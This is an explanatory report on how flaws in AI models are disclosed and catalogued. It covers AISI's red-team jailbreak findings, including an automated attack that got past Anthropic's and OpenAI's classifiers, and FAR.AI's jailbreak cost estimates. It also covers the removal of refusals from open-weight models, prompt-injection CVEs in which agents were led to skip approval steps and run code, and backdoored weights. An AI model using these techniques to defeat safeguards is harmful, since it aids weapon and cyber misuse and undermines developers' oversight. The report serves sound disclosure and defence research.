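Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pose as attackers to test developers' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, but that the effort required had changed. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that drew out help with biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak.

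That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but only for one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, reported about five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that a model's general ability had little to do with its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). AISI attributes the improvement to the money and effort that companies spend on defences, so a developer cannot expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

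AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reported that one for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. According to the security firm Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account, OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

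These times come from experts with unusual help. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. On current evidence, a jailbreak nearly always remains after a repair, so the time an expert needs to find one is a more useful measure of the repair than whether any remains.

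Automation could make that measure less reassuring. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack on the classifiers that protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic's classifiers had earlier withstood more than 3,700 hours of human attack with only one full success. The automated attack got through with about 660,000 queries and cost $330. With basic extra prompting, the model's answers scored an average of 68% on a set of questions about biological misuse. Getting through OpenAI's classifier took about 800,000 queries and cost $210.

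Few criminals could repeat this attack yet. AISI took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The companies had also exempted AISI's accounts from bans, and an ordinary account that triggered so many alarms would probably have been shut down. But the attack is a general procedure for finding jailbreaks, so blocking one jailbreak does not stop it from finding another. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough and recommends watching for suspicious patterns across many requests. Both companies have developed defences specific to this attack.

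*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), which Davies helped write, casts doubt on that recommendation. It found that attackers can exploit the way such defences group related requests. The researchers tested only their own version of the defence, not a company's live system, so other designs may hold up better.

### Google's case against quick fixes

Google does not accept jailbreak reports in its vulnerability disclosure programme. It says fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that claim, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

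A comparison of four leading models supports them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in the test. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belonged to a known class that other developers already defend against. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so the comparison gives his side better data but is not independent support.

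A developer can block a particular jailbreak, and many similar ones, within days. Google is right that nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, and AISI's record suggests that this will take a long time, but that is a poor reason to turn away reports that would help developers block individual ones. Software companies still accept reports of individual memory errors, even though they have not eliminated such errors either.

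### Models that the developer cannot reach

All of this assumes the developer controls the model. Releasing a safer version of an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any separate classifier. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

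Old copies of ordinary software are a problem too, but the surgeries that ran Larch's server wanted the patch because it protected them. Someone who wants harmful help from a model has good reason to keep the unpatched version. People also fine-tune open models (train them further for their own purposes) and share the results. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, warns that programmes must now account for these uncontrolled derivatives.

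A developer has the best chance to protect an open model before releasing it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may keep the model from ever learning what an attacker wants from it. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering worked well for open protein models and did little harm to their other abilities. However, fine-tuning the model after release may undo this protection.

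An attack may also work on models from several companies. Developers train their models on much of the same text and teach them to refuse in similar ways, so the models can share weaknesses even though they share no code. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast from September 2026, a researcher describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading commercial systems. An attacker can therefore practise on an open-weight model in private, where no company will notice the failed attempts.

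This complicates publication. Larch and the maker of the backup product could fix the same library and announce the fix on the same day. If one AI developer blocks a jailbreak and the researcher then publishes it, she may expose several other companies' models, along with open models that nobody can repair. She would need a way to warn all the companies first, and she may not know which ones are affected.

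### Two disclosures that went to plan

Researchers have successfully used the software disclosure process for some flaws in AI models. On 11 July 2023, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities found they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including some people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) 90 days later, on 28 November.

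By early December, ChatGPT was responding to the kind of request used in the exploit with a warning about OpenAI's terms. The researchers had pointed out that such a block stops one exploit but leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. The memorised passages would stay in the model's weights until someone trained a new model, and another technique might still extract them.

The second case ended more cleanly. On 11 March 2024, Carlini and a partly different group published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They had recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. This layer turns a model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. They also worked out the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

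The group had told every company it knew to be vulnerable, and had obtained OpenAI's permission before extracting the layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper appeared. The attack depended on numerical detail that the interfaces gave to programmers, so the companies could counter it without retraining their models. The changes removed options that some programmers had used for legitimate work. Of the flaws in this section, this one was most like Larch's, because its cause was a feature that the owners could find and restrict.

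### Whether to set a deadline

Some of the best evidence for deadlines comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compared how quickly vendors patched bugs before and after public disclosure. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a bug was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the bug was public. AI developers also care about their reputations, so publicity probably speeds up their repairs too, but only when someone knows how to fix the flaw.

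AI developers need less time than software vendors in one respect. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, one change protects every user at once, so users don't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a patch.

The danger of publishing too early, however, can be much greater. If Larch had missed its deadline, a public warning would still have helped the surgeries, which could have disconnected their servers. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon endangers people who may never have used the chatbot and could do little with a warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They still want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, which some companies' non-disclosure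 agreements forbid.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help towards near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible fix. The category covers ordinary software vulnerabilities and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait while the developer makes a genuine effort to fix the problem.

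Behavioural flaws include manipulation, bad responses to people in mental distress, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For these flaws, Transluce sets no deadline and may publish without warning the developer. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. This approach makes sense for a flaw like the surgery chatbot's wrong painkiller limit, because attackers would gain almost nothing from the news and patients could stop relying on the chatbot the same day.

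Transluce's policy works less well when a dangerous flaw has no good fix. AISI's automated attack produces universal jailbreaks, which Transluce lists as security vulnerabilities. But AISI says this is not a one-off attack that a developer can patch, so it arguably fails Transluce's requirement of a specific fix. If it counts as a behavioural flaw instead, the policy sets no deadline for one of the most serious problems in the field.

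Transluce's exceptions address this problem by letting it publish some facts about a flaw and withhold others. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when the flaw is in an open-weight model. It may also keep some examples of an attack private to test whether a repair works. This is sensible because a developer that had seen every example could train its classifier to recognise only those.

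AISI handled its automated attack in much the same way. It told Anthropic and OpenAI first, then published the general idea and the results, but withheld the code, the working jailbreaks and some details of the procedure. Defenders could learn from the publication that classifiers alone were not enough, but a capable attacker could learn from it too, even though the withheld material made the attack harder to copy.

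A fixed deadline therefore makes sense for announcing that a flaw exists, how serious it is and what the developer has done about it. Sixty or 90 days should be enough, and a developer with no repair by then should have to admit it. Publishing the working attack is a separate decision, which depends on whether the repair stops close variants and whether other companies' models are still exposed. If the attack also works on a dangerous open-weight model, it may never be safe to publish.

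## Which AI flaws are given CVE numbers?

Larch's bug had a CVE number, so the surgeries, the maker of the backup product and the companies that sell security scanners could be sure they were referring to the same bug. AI flaws get these numbers mostly when the fault is in the ordinary software around a model. A jailbreak will almost certainly not get one, and neither will the wrong painkiller limit that the daughter reported.

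### The rules

The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, start with the usual definition of a vulnerability, an exploitable weakness that harms a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. They extend it to conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Much of the dispute over AI concerns the word "security". For example, an AI developer's ban on helping people make weapons is a policy, but the developer may not regard it as a security policy.

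A CNA should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is or will be public, and the product falls within the CNA's scope. It must not decide solely by the type of technology, and the Program lists cloud services, AI and machine learning as examples. The lack of a fix is not a reason to refuse a number. A CNA that still can't decide after an honest effort should assign one so that people can at least identify and discuss the problem.

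A CVE number is less obviously useful for a vulnerability in a hosted service, because the company repairs it on its own servers and customers have nothing to install. CNAs should still disclose and number the vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone outside the company needs to act on it or assess the risk. The company may fix milder vulnerabilities without announcing them, and a CNA must not number a vulnerability that nobody intends to make public. The CVE Program's 2024 rules required a special tag on records whose affected products all existed only as hosted services.

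Microsoft began publishing CVE numbers in June 2024 for cloud vulnerabilities that required no action from users, and Google later did the same. The CVE Board, which governs the CVE Program, discussed these records in December 2024. Its minutes include a concern that other CNAs would misunderstand their obligations (CVE Board, 2024).

If a vendor has the first chance to number a flaw that is already public, but declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root thinks there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to number it within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

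### Five flaws

Here is how the rules would probably apply to five kinds of AI flaw.

| Flaw | Security harm? | What could a record list as affected? | Number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model file runs hidden code when a program opens it | Yes | Versions of the program | Yes |
| A prompt injection makes a product leak private data | Yes | Versions of the product | Yes, though perhaps not for a hosted service |
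| A universal jailbreak works on a hosted chatbot | Disputed | The chatbot, on certain dates | Very unlikely |
| Someone has planted a backdoor in a weight file | Yes | The file | Possibly |
| A chatbot gives a false answer | Not unless an attacker caused it | The chatbot, on certain dates | No |

**Unsafe loading.** Users receive a model's weights as a file. Some file formats can carry program code as well as numbers, and a loading program without safeguards will run that code when it opens the file. If the surgery's contractor tries out a booby-trapped model, the model's author may be able to take over the contractor's computer, even if the model itself doesn't work. The weakness is in the loading program, which its maintainers can change, and CWE lists the mistake as CWE-502 (deserialisation of untrusted data).

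How many numbers to assign is less obvious. Larch and the maker of the backup product shared one because they shared the faulty code. Several programs might instead use the same file format insecurely, each in its own code. Each program gets its own number if the format can be used securely. Otherwise, one number covers them all.

CVE-2024-3303 is a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform where programming teams store code and track tasks. An attacker could use it to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a team's task list that outsiders should not see. GitLab published the CVE record in February 2025, and it appears in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European database that republishes CVE records. The flaw dates back to version 16.0, and the record lists 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the releases that fixed it. A company running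 GitLab could check whether it was affected as easily as Larch's surgeries could.

According to *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, the CVE Program's AI working group distinguished early on between prompt injections that cause a familiar security problem, such as exposing personal data, and those that merely get past a detector. The first kind can qualify for a CVE number, but the second generally doesn't. The GitLab flaw is clearly of the first kind.

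The record classifies the flaw as CWE-1427, the weakness type that gives the GCVE page its title. This type covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. Neutralising an input means making it harmless before a program uses it. A programmer can do this with a database by sending a customer's name separately from the command, so that the database never treats the name as an instruction. A language model processes the developer's instructions and outside text as one sequence, and programmers have no equally reliable way to keep them apart. CWE-1427 nevertheless places the fault in how the product builds its prompts, so a CNA can use it without deciding whether the model is defective.

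*Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), attributes the entry to a June 2024 submission by Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian. GCVE lists only 19 records under it, the newest from October 2026. That probably undercounts numbered prompt injections, because the CVE Program recommends CWE labels but doesn't require them, and a CNA may choose a label for the resulting damage instead.

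Several recent records involve agents that can run commands:

- In GitLab again, a logged-in user could add text to an AI agent's instructions and cause it to run commands that appeared to come from other users.
- In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a crafted prompt could get around the step where a person approves an action, and then run code on the agent's computer.
- In MoviePilot, an open-source media program, instructions hidden in web pages or download listings could take over the machine.
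- In Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents, an attacker could steal passwords and delete a programmer's files.

GitLab and Amazon both told users to install a new version of the software. Amazon's update fixed the approval step but presumably did not make any model harder to fool.

Suppose a researcher requests a CVE number for a universal jailbreak that makes a popular chatbot help people break into computer networks. The victims would be the owners of any networks that users then attacked. The jailbreak itself wouldn't expose the developer's private files or take down its service. The researcher could argue that it violates the developer's policy against such help, but the developer could answer that this policy governs acceptable use rather than security.

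Another rule counts against her. The CVE Program tells CNAs that a way to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally be treated as a vulnerability. Classifiers are imperfect, and AISI's testers have kept finding universal jailbreaks in the systems they examine. The Program makes exceptions where a technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation mistake. The filter at the DEF CON trial might have met the second exception, because the organisers had connected it so that it sent harmful requests back to OLMo.

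The CVE Program's 2024 rules gave a different exception, for a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern but fails to do so. That would have suited AI well, since a researcher could have cited whatever protection a company advertised. By August 2026 the Program had replaced that example.

OpenAI, which is a CNA, does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other problems with model behaviour or content in its own products, under a policy it published on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025). It tells people to report these problems through separate channels. OpenAI also generally reserves no numbers for server-side issues, but it usually assigns them to exploitable, important flaws in software it distributes. If the GitLab leak had happened in the hosted version of ChatGPT, it would therefore probably not have received a number, although Microsoft and Google do number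 some flaws of this kind.

OpenAI's treatment of hosted services is in tension with the rule against deciding on the type of technology alone. But OpenAI does qualify its position with "generally", and the CVE Program lets companies fix minor flaws without announcing them. A researcher who disagrees with OpenAI can publish the flaw, and OpenAI's written refusal then sends the question to a Root. Publishing is a poor option for a dangerous jailbreak if the detail needed to convince the Root would also help attackers. If the researcher keeps the flaw private and OpenAI maintains that no vulnerability exists, she has to use the Program's dispute procedure.

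CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) may count a malicious change to a product as a vulnerability, for example a backdoor added to a popular open model. They must not assign numbers to general-purpose malicious code, so a model that its author designed to be malicious might not qualify. They also must not number faults that people plant for research, which excludes the copy of Llama that researchers backdoored for an experiment.

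Models derived from a backdoored model are harder to number. If hundreds of people have fine-tuned the original and shared the results, many of the new models may have inherited the backdoor. Products that share vulnerable code must share a CVE number, but fine-tuning changes the weights, and it isn't clear whether altered weights count as the same code. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate numbers, which could mean hundreds of records for one backdoor.

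The surgery's chatbot gave a false answer that doubled the daily limit for a painkiller, which could seriously harm a patient. Under the CVE Program's rules, this isn't a vulnerability if no attacker was involved and no security policy was broken. It would be one if someone had broken into the chatbot's document collection and altered the leaflet. If the cause was code that mixed up two patients' conversations, that bug could also get a CVE number, because it exposed one patient's information to another.

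### NVIDIA's argument against numbering models

The most detailed argument against giving CVE numbers to models is *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software for running models. It says most proposals to number a model's flaws are really about something else. Some describe bugs in the program that loads or serves the model, and NVIDIA would give the number to that program. Others describe tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly handle by checking where files came from. The rest concern statistical properties of models, such as bias or a tendency to memorise training data, and NVIDIA wants application developers to guard against these.

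NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In blind SQL injection, a poorly written website passes an attacker's text to its database as part of a command, and the attacker uses the website's responses to work out secret data one bit at a time. The database works as intended, so the CVE number goes to the website.

To decide whether a model should get a number, NVIDIA asks two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended inference function, in a way that violates a security property? (Inference is the calculation that turns an input into an output.)
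2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users identify and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Its one real exception is for deliberately poisoned training data, which can leave a backdoor in a particular weight file. Users can identify that file, so a CVE number might be worthwhile, though NVIDIA thinks supply chain checks will often work better.

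The disclosures that Carlini and his colleagues made to OpenAI give this argument mixed support. NVIDIA's approach fits the attack that recovered the models' final layer well, because the companies countered it by changing their interfaces. It fits the extraction of memorised training data less well, because the data stayed in the model's weights after OpenAI blocked the exploit. If a developer releases the weights of such a model, an attacker can run it without the applications that NVIDIA expects to provide protection.

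### Do the tests beg the question?

As NVIDIA applies the question about intended function, a model's function is to calculate outputs from its weights, so almost nothing it produces can be a failure. Larch's server also ran its code exactly as written when it released patients' letters, but that was still a bug because the people who made and used the server wanted it to keep the letters private. AI developers spend a lot of effort training models to refuse certain requests, so refusing is surely part of what they intend, and a jailbroken model has failed to do it. NVIDIA could reasonably argue that this failure violates no security property, but it would have to defend that claim separately, because "the model performed inference as designed" doesn't support it.

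NVIDIA's exception for backdoors has the same problem. A backdoored model also applies its weights as trained. It differs from an ordinary model in that an attacker planted the fault and users can identify the bad file, neither of which depends on whether inference worked.

Whether a CVE number would help users is a much better question, because evidence can answer it. NVIDIA argues that any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack, so a record for one model would only repeat what everyone knows. But FAR.AI's estimates of jailbreak costs showed that models differ a great deal in how well they resist attacks, and a company choosing between models would want to know about those differences.

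The CVE List already contains weaknesses that many products share. The CVE Program cites CVE-2004-2761 as a case where advances in computing power made an existing cryptographic algorithm insecure. Spectre, which affected processors from several manufacturers, also has CVE numbers. When a function cannot be used securely, the Program's rules call for a single CVE number to cover every product that relies on it. NVIDIA's requirement that a flaw be specific to one model is therefore stricter than the Program's rules.

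### The case for numbering model flaws

Some people in security have long wanted to extend the CVE system to AI models. On AI Village's site, Cattell described Coordinated Flaw Disclosure as the minimum set of changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* for adding new AI vulnerability standards to established frameworks such as the CVE Program. CISA has recommended that AI engineers track flaws in models with something like CVE.

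In the podcast *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, the AI security firm StackAware calls CISA's recommendation "pretty bad". The firm complains that CVE records already create a lot of noise and that AI systems, which can behave differently each time, would add more.

That objection is partly based on a misunderstanding of what CVE numbers are for. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a system for naming things, and Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out that an organisation can't tell from a record what to fix first. A number for a model flaw would let a researcher, a developer and a customer confirm they were discussing the same problem, even if the customer then decided to ignore it.

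Jailbreaks would be hard to number even if everyone agreed that they were vulnerabilities. A CVE record should contain enough detail to distinguish a flaw from similar ones, but for a jailbreak, the researcher may want to withhold those details. The CVE Program also gives separate numbers to vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently. A retrained classifier may block a whole family of jailbreaks at once, which suggests one number per family, but there is no agreed way to divide jailbreaks into families. If a repair cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 5%, the CNA has to decide whether to list the product as fixed and whether to give the remaining weakness a new number or keep the old one.

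CVE numbers would probably be most useful for specific flaws in open-weight models. The weights are in a file that doesn't change, many organisations may be running it, and they can replace it if they learn it has a backdoor or reveals personal data. A number would be less useful to the users of a hosted chatbot, who can't install a fix themselves. Researchers and rival developers would still benefit from a shared name for a serious jailbreak, but that name could come from a catalogue outside the CVE Program.

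### The working group's playbook

The CVE Program has been working on guidance for AI since it formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to Zafran. At the Board's December 2024 meeting, one member called the work urgent because outside organisations might otherwise decide what CVE numbers should cover in AI. The group then surveyed opinion on which cases deserved a number, and in January 2025 it told the Board that the results were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Board, 2025). Since specialists who had volunteered to work on the subject disagreed, individual CNAs probably would too.

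A first draft of an AI playbook was due for review on 12 May 2025, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records (CVE Program, 2025). On 1 October, the working group presented the CVE Board with a draft for organisations that release products containing AI, which concentrated on unsafe model loading and prompt injection (CVE Board, 2025). The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The Board discussed whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post, and wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

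The Program does not appear to have published the playbook since then. Its August 2026 rules suggest other documents for CNAs to consult, including guidance on disputes and end-of-life products. None of the listed documents is about AI, though the list isn't meant to be complete. More than a year after the Board saw the draft, CNAs appear to be deciding AI cases under the general rules and their own policies, such as OpenAI's.

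### How many AI flaws are on the list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: records unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI itself. He built a system of AI agents to do this, in which some agents proposed a category and others criticised the choice. The system then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types from NIST.

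| Category | Share of all records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related records | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from Maugeri's percentages. About two-thirds of the AI-related records were about traditional vulnerabilities. CNAs had been publishing more adversarial cases since 2024, but some of NIST's attack types remained rare.

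The adversarial count is quite sensitive to sorting errors. If the agents wrongly put one in every 200 unrelated records into that category, they would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the category's total. Many CVE records are also too brief to show what part AI played, so Maugeri recommends that future studies read the full advisories as well.

Even with a perfect count, we could not tell whether most AI flaws are ordinary software flaws. Maugeri's system received only records that CNAs had already screened using the Program's definition, which leaves out nearly all jailbreaks and false answers. A company like OpenAI can therefore receive thousands of reports about its models' behaviour without adding anything to the CVE List.

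## Can an outsider report an AI flaw, and is it legal to look for one?

The researcher who found Larch's bug needed somewhere to send her report and some assurance that the company would not sue her. People who find flaws in AI products often have neither. More than a third of AI vendors have no channel for reports, and several of the largest developers do not accept reports of jailbreaks through theirs. Testing a model's safeguards also tends to violate the terms that every user accepts.

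### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, drew their sample from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. The 264 companies make models, build applications on them or sell tools for training them. The sample excludes companies that only install a chatbot on their website, so the surgery would not be in it.

The team searched company websites, the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web, and found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% of the companies paid for reports, 16% had a disclosure programme without payment, and another 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. Only 8% of the companies that make models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms. Those platforms may be harder for outsiders to reach and attack than a public chatbot.

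The 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws made up 18% of the sample. The acceptance rates for particular kinds of flaw are based on even fewer policies, because each policy names only a few kinds.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
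| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks therefore means three policies out of eleven, and a change in one company's policy would move it by nine points. For hallucinations, the rate is one in seven, or 14%, although Piao and colleagues also give 17%. The general pattern is clearer than any single figure, with companies accepting reports of flaws that expose their data or intellectual property but hesitating over flaws in what a model tells people.

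Some companies gave reasons for excluding certain flaws. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five said such flaws could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, argued that nobody could patch them directly.

Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That reasoning suits ordinary web security, where a trick that works only on your own account harms nobody else, but it applies less well to a jailbreak that helps someone break into a hospital's network, because the hospital is harmed without being part of the session.

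Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups by their attitude to AI reports:

- **Proactive** companies (46) explain which AI flaws they want to hear about, or at least give a separate address for them.
- **Silent** companies (115) accept reports but have no AI rules of their own.
- **Restrictive** companies (103) refuse AI reports or have no channel.

These labels can mislead. A company can count as proactive while refusing some AI reports, as long as its rules are clear. Google and Meta are among the nine companies that the study calls active supporters, the most welcoming part of the proactive group, yet neither accepts jailbreaks in its disclosure programme. The restrictive group consists almost entirely of the 96 companies with no reporting channel. Only seven companies explicitly refused AI reports. One was Tripadvisor, which excluded them in December 2018, the earliest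 mention of AI that the study found in any policy.

A policy that does not mention AI flaws is also hard to interpret. The policy of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did not mention them, but the company still fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Another 49 companies whose policies omit AI flaws use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. These platforms have added a category for AI flaws to their forms, so a researcher can select it without knowing whether the company wants the report.

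Companies' rules may have changed since the study. At least 20 companies updated their AI rules in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025. Piao and colleagues also could not see the scope of private programmes, which may accept flaws that the public ones exclude.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the recorded incidents involving these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The incident records came largely from news reports, which probably overrepresent newsworthy failures. Piao and colleagues want companies to track these problems and share data with outside researchers, but they do not conclude that companies should pay for reports about them.

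The daughter who spotted the wrong painkiller limit may also not know whose model the surgery's chatbot runs on. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its maker or tell people which model they use and where its maker accepts reports.

### Filling in the form

Once a researcher finds a channel, she has to work out what will happen to her report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems in the survey behind FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to several organisations. The systems belonged to developers (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), public agencies, coordination centres such as CERT/CC, and AI incident databases.

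Three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their reporting forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

A short form is easier to complete, but it may not give the developer enough information to reproduce the flaw. Developers told the survey team that they needed to know which version of a model had failed and how the user had accessed it. Someone might use Claude, for example, on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Developers also needed the user's location, which can affect which laws apply. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

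Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, because a public flaw is more urgent. Only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 specialists from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which added to the confusion.

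The survey covered well-known forms, so it cannot show how a typical AI company handles reports. Longpre and colleagues were also designing a tool to reduce the inconsistencies they were looking for. But anyone can check the comparison by counting the fields on each form, and the forms differ enough that choosing the right one takes some work.

### Where a jailbreak report goes

If the researcher who found a jailbreak for cyberattacks does not want to join a paid programme, her options depend heavily on whose model it is.

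| Developer and subject | Route for an unpaid report | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks using Claude Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne | No non-disclosure agreement, and publication after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, biological threats | Public form for universal jailbreaks | No stated deadline for a reply |
| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Email | Asks for enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak |
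| OpenAI | Feedback form for model behaviour, under its 2024 terms | Safe harbour, normally without payment |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a form for legal complaints | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email | One reporter received only an automated reply |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | None |

Anthropic alone has several routes for reporting flaws. Its Responsible Disclosure Policy, dated February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with their responses, but invites people to email jailbreaks to the company's user safety team. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 also excludes jailbreaks and gives a different email address for them. The company's older unpaid programme on HackerOne has closed, and Anthropic now directs security reports to the bounty.

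Anthropic also has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. In May 2025, it began accepting reports of those that people had found on social media and other public platforms (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page invited people to submit any they had identified. The page did not promise a reply or explain when a reporter could publish.

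The most open route is for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, where anyone can submit a report. Anthropic launched it on HackerOne after restoring access to Claude Fable 5, which the US government had shut down over an alleged jailbreak. Researchers may tell other developers if the same jailbreak works on their models.

Anthropic also published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. For example, they should block writing ransomware but allow repairing a known vulnerability. Anthropic designed the classifiers to block some harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. With this list, a researcher can tell whether she has found a serious failure or only got past an overcautious filter. She can also tell what Anthropic does not count as a failure, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, which the company publishes anyway.

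OpenAI has long kept jailbreak reports out of its main bounty programme. In a July 2024 copy of the programme on Bugcrowd, OpenAI directed reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations to a feedback form. In March 2026, it opened a second public bounty for safety problems, including agents that attackers can hijack, but excluded jailbreaks from that one too (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each pay for some biological jailbreaks through private programmes, which require applicants to sign non-disclosure agreements.

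Google divides attacks on a model's instructions into four categories, and Longpre and colleagues found that its reward programme accepted three. Reports of content rule violations go through a separate channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons that Google recommends. They could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that had produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. The inability to describe the method is a serious gap for anyone reporting a universal jailbreak, because engineers need the method more than any single answer.

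Microsoft has explained more fully than most companies how it treats AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that it had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in their study and that it publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. Microsoft's definition of one type of attack, in which someone makes small changes to an input, requires the output to be "deterministic, but highly unexpected". A bug like Larch's would fit that definition better than an attack that works one time in five.

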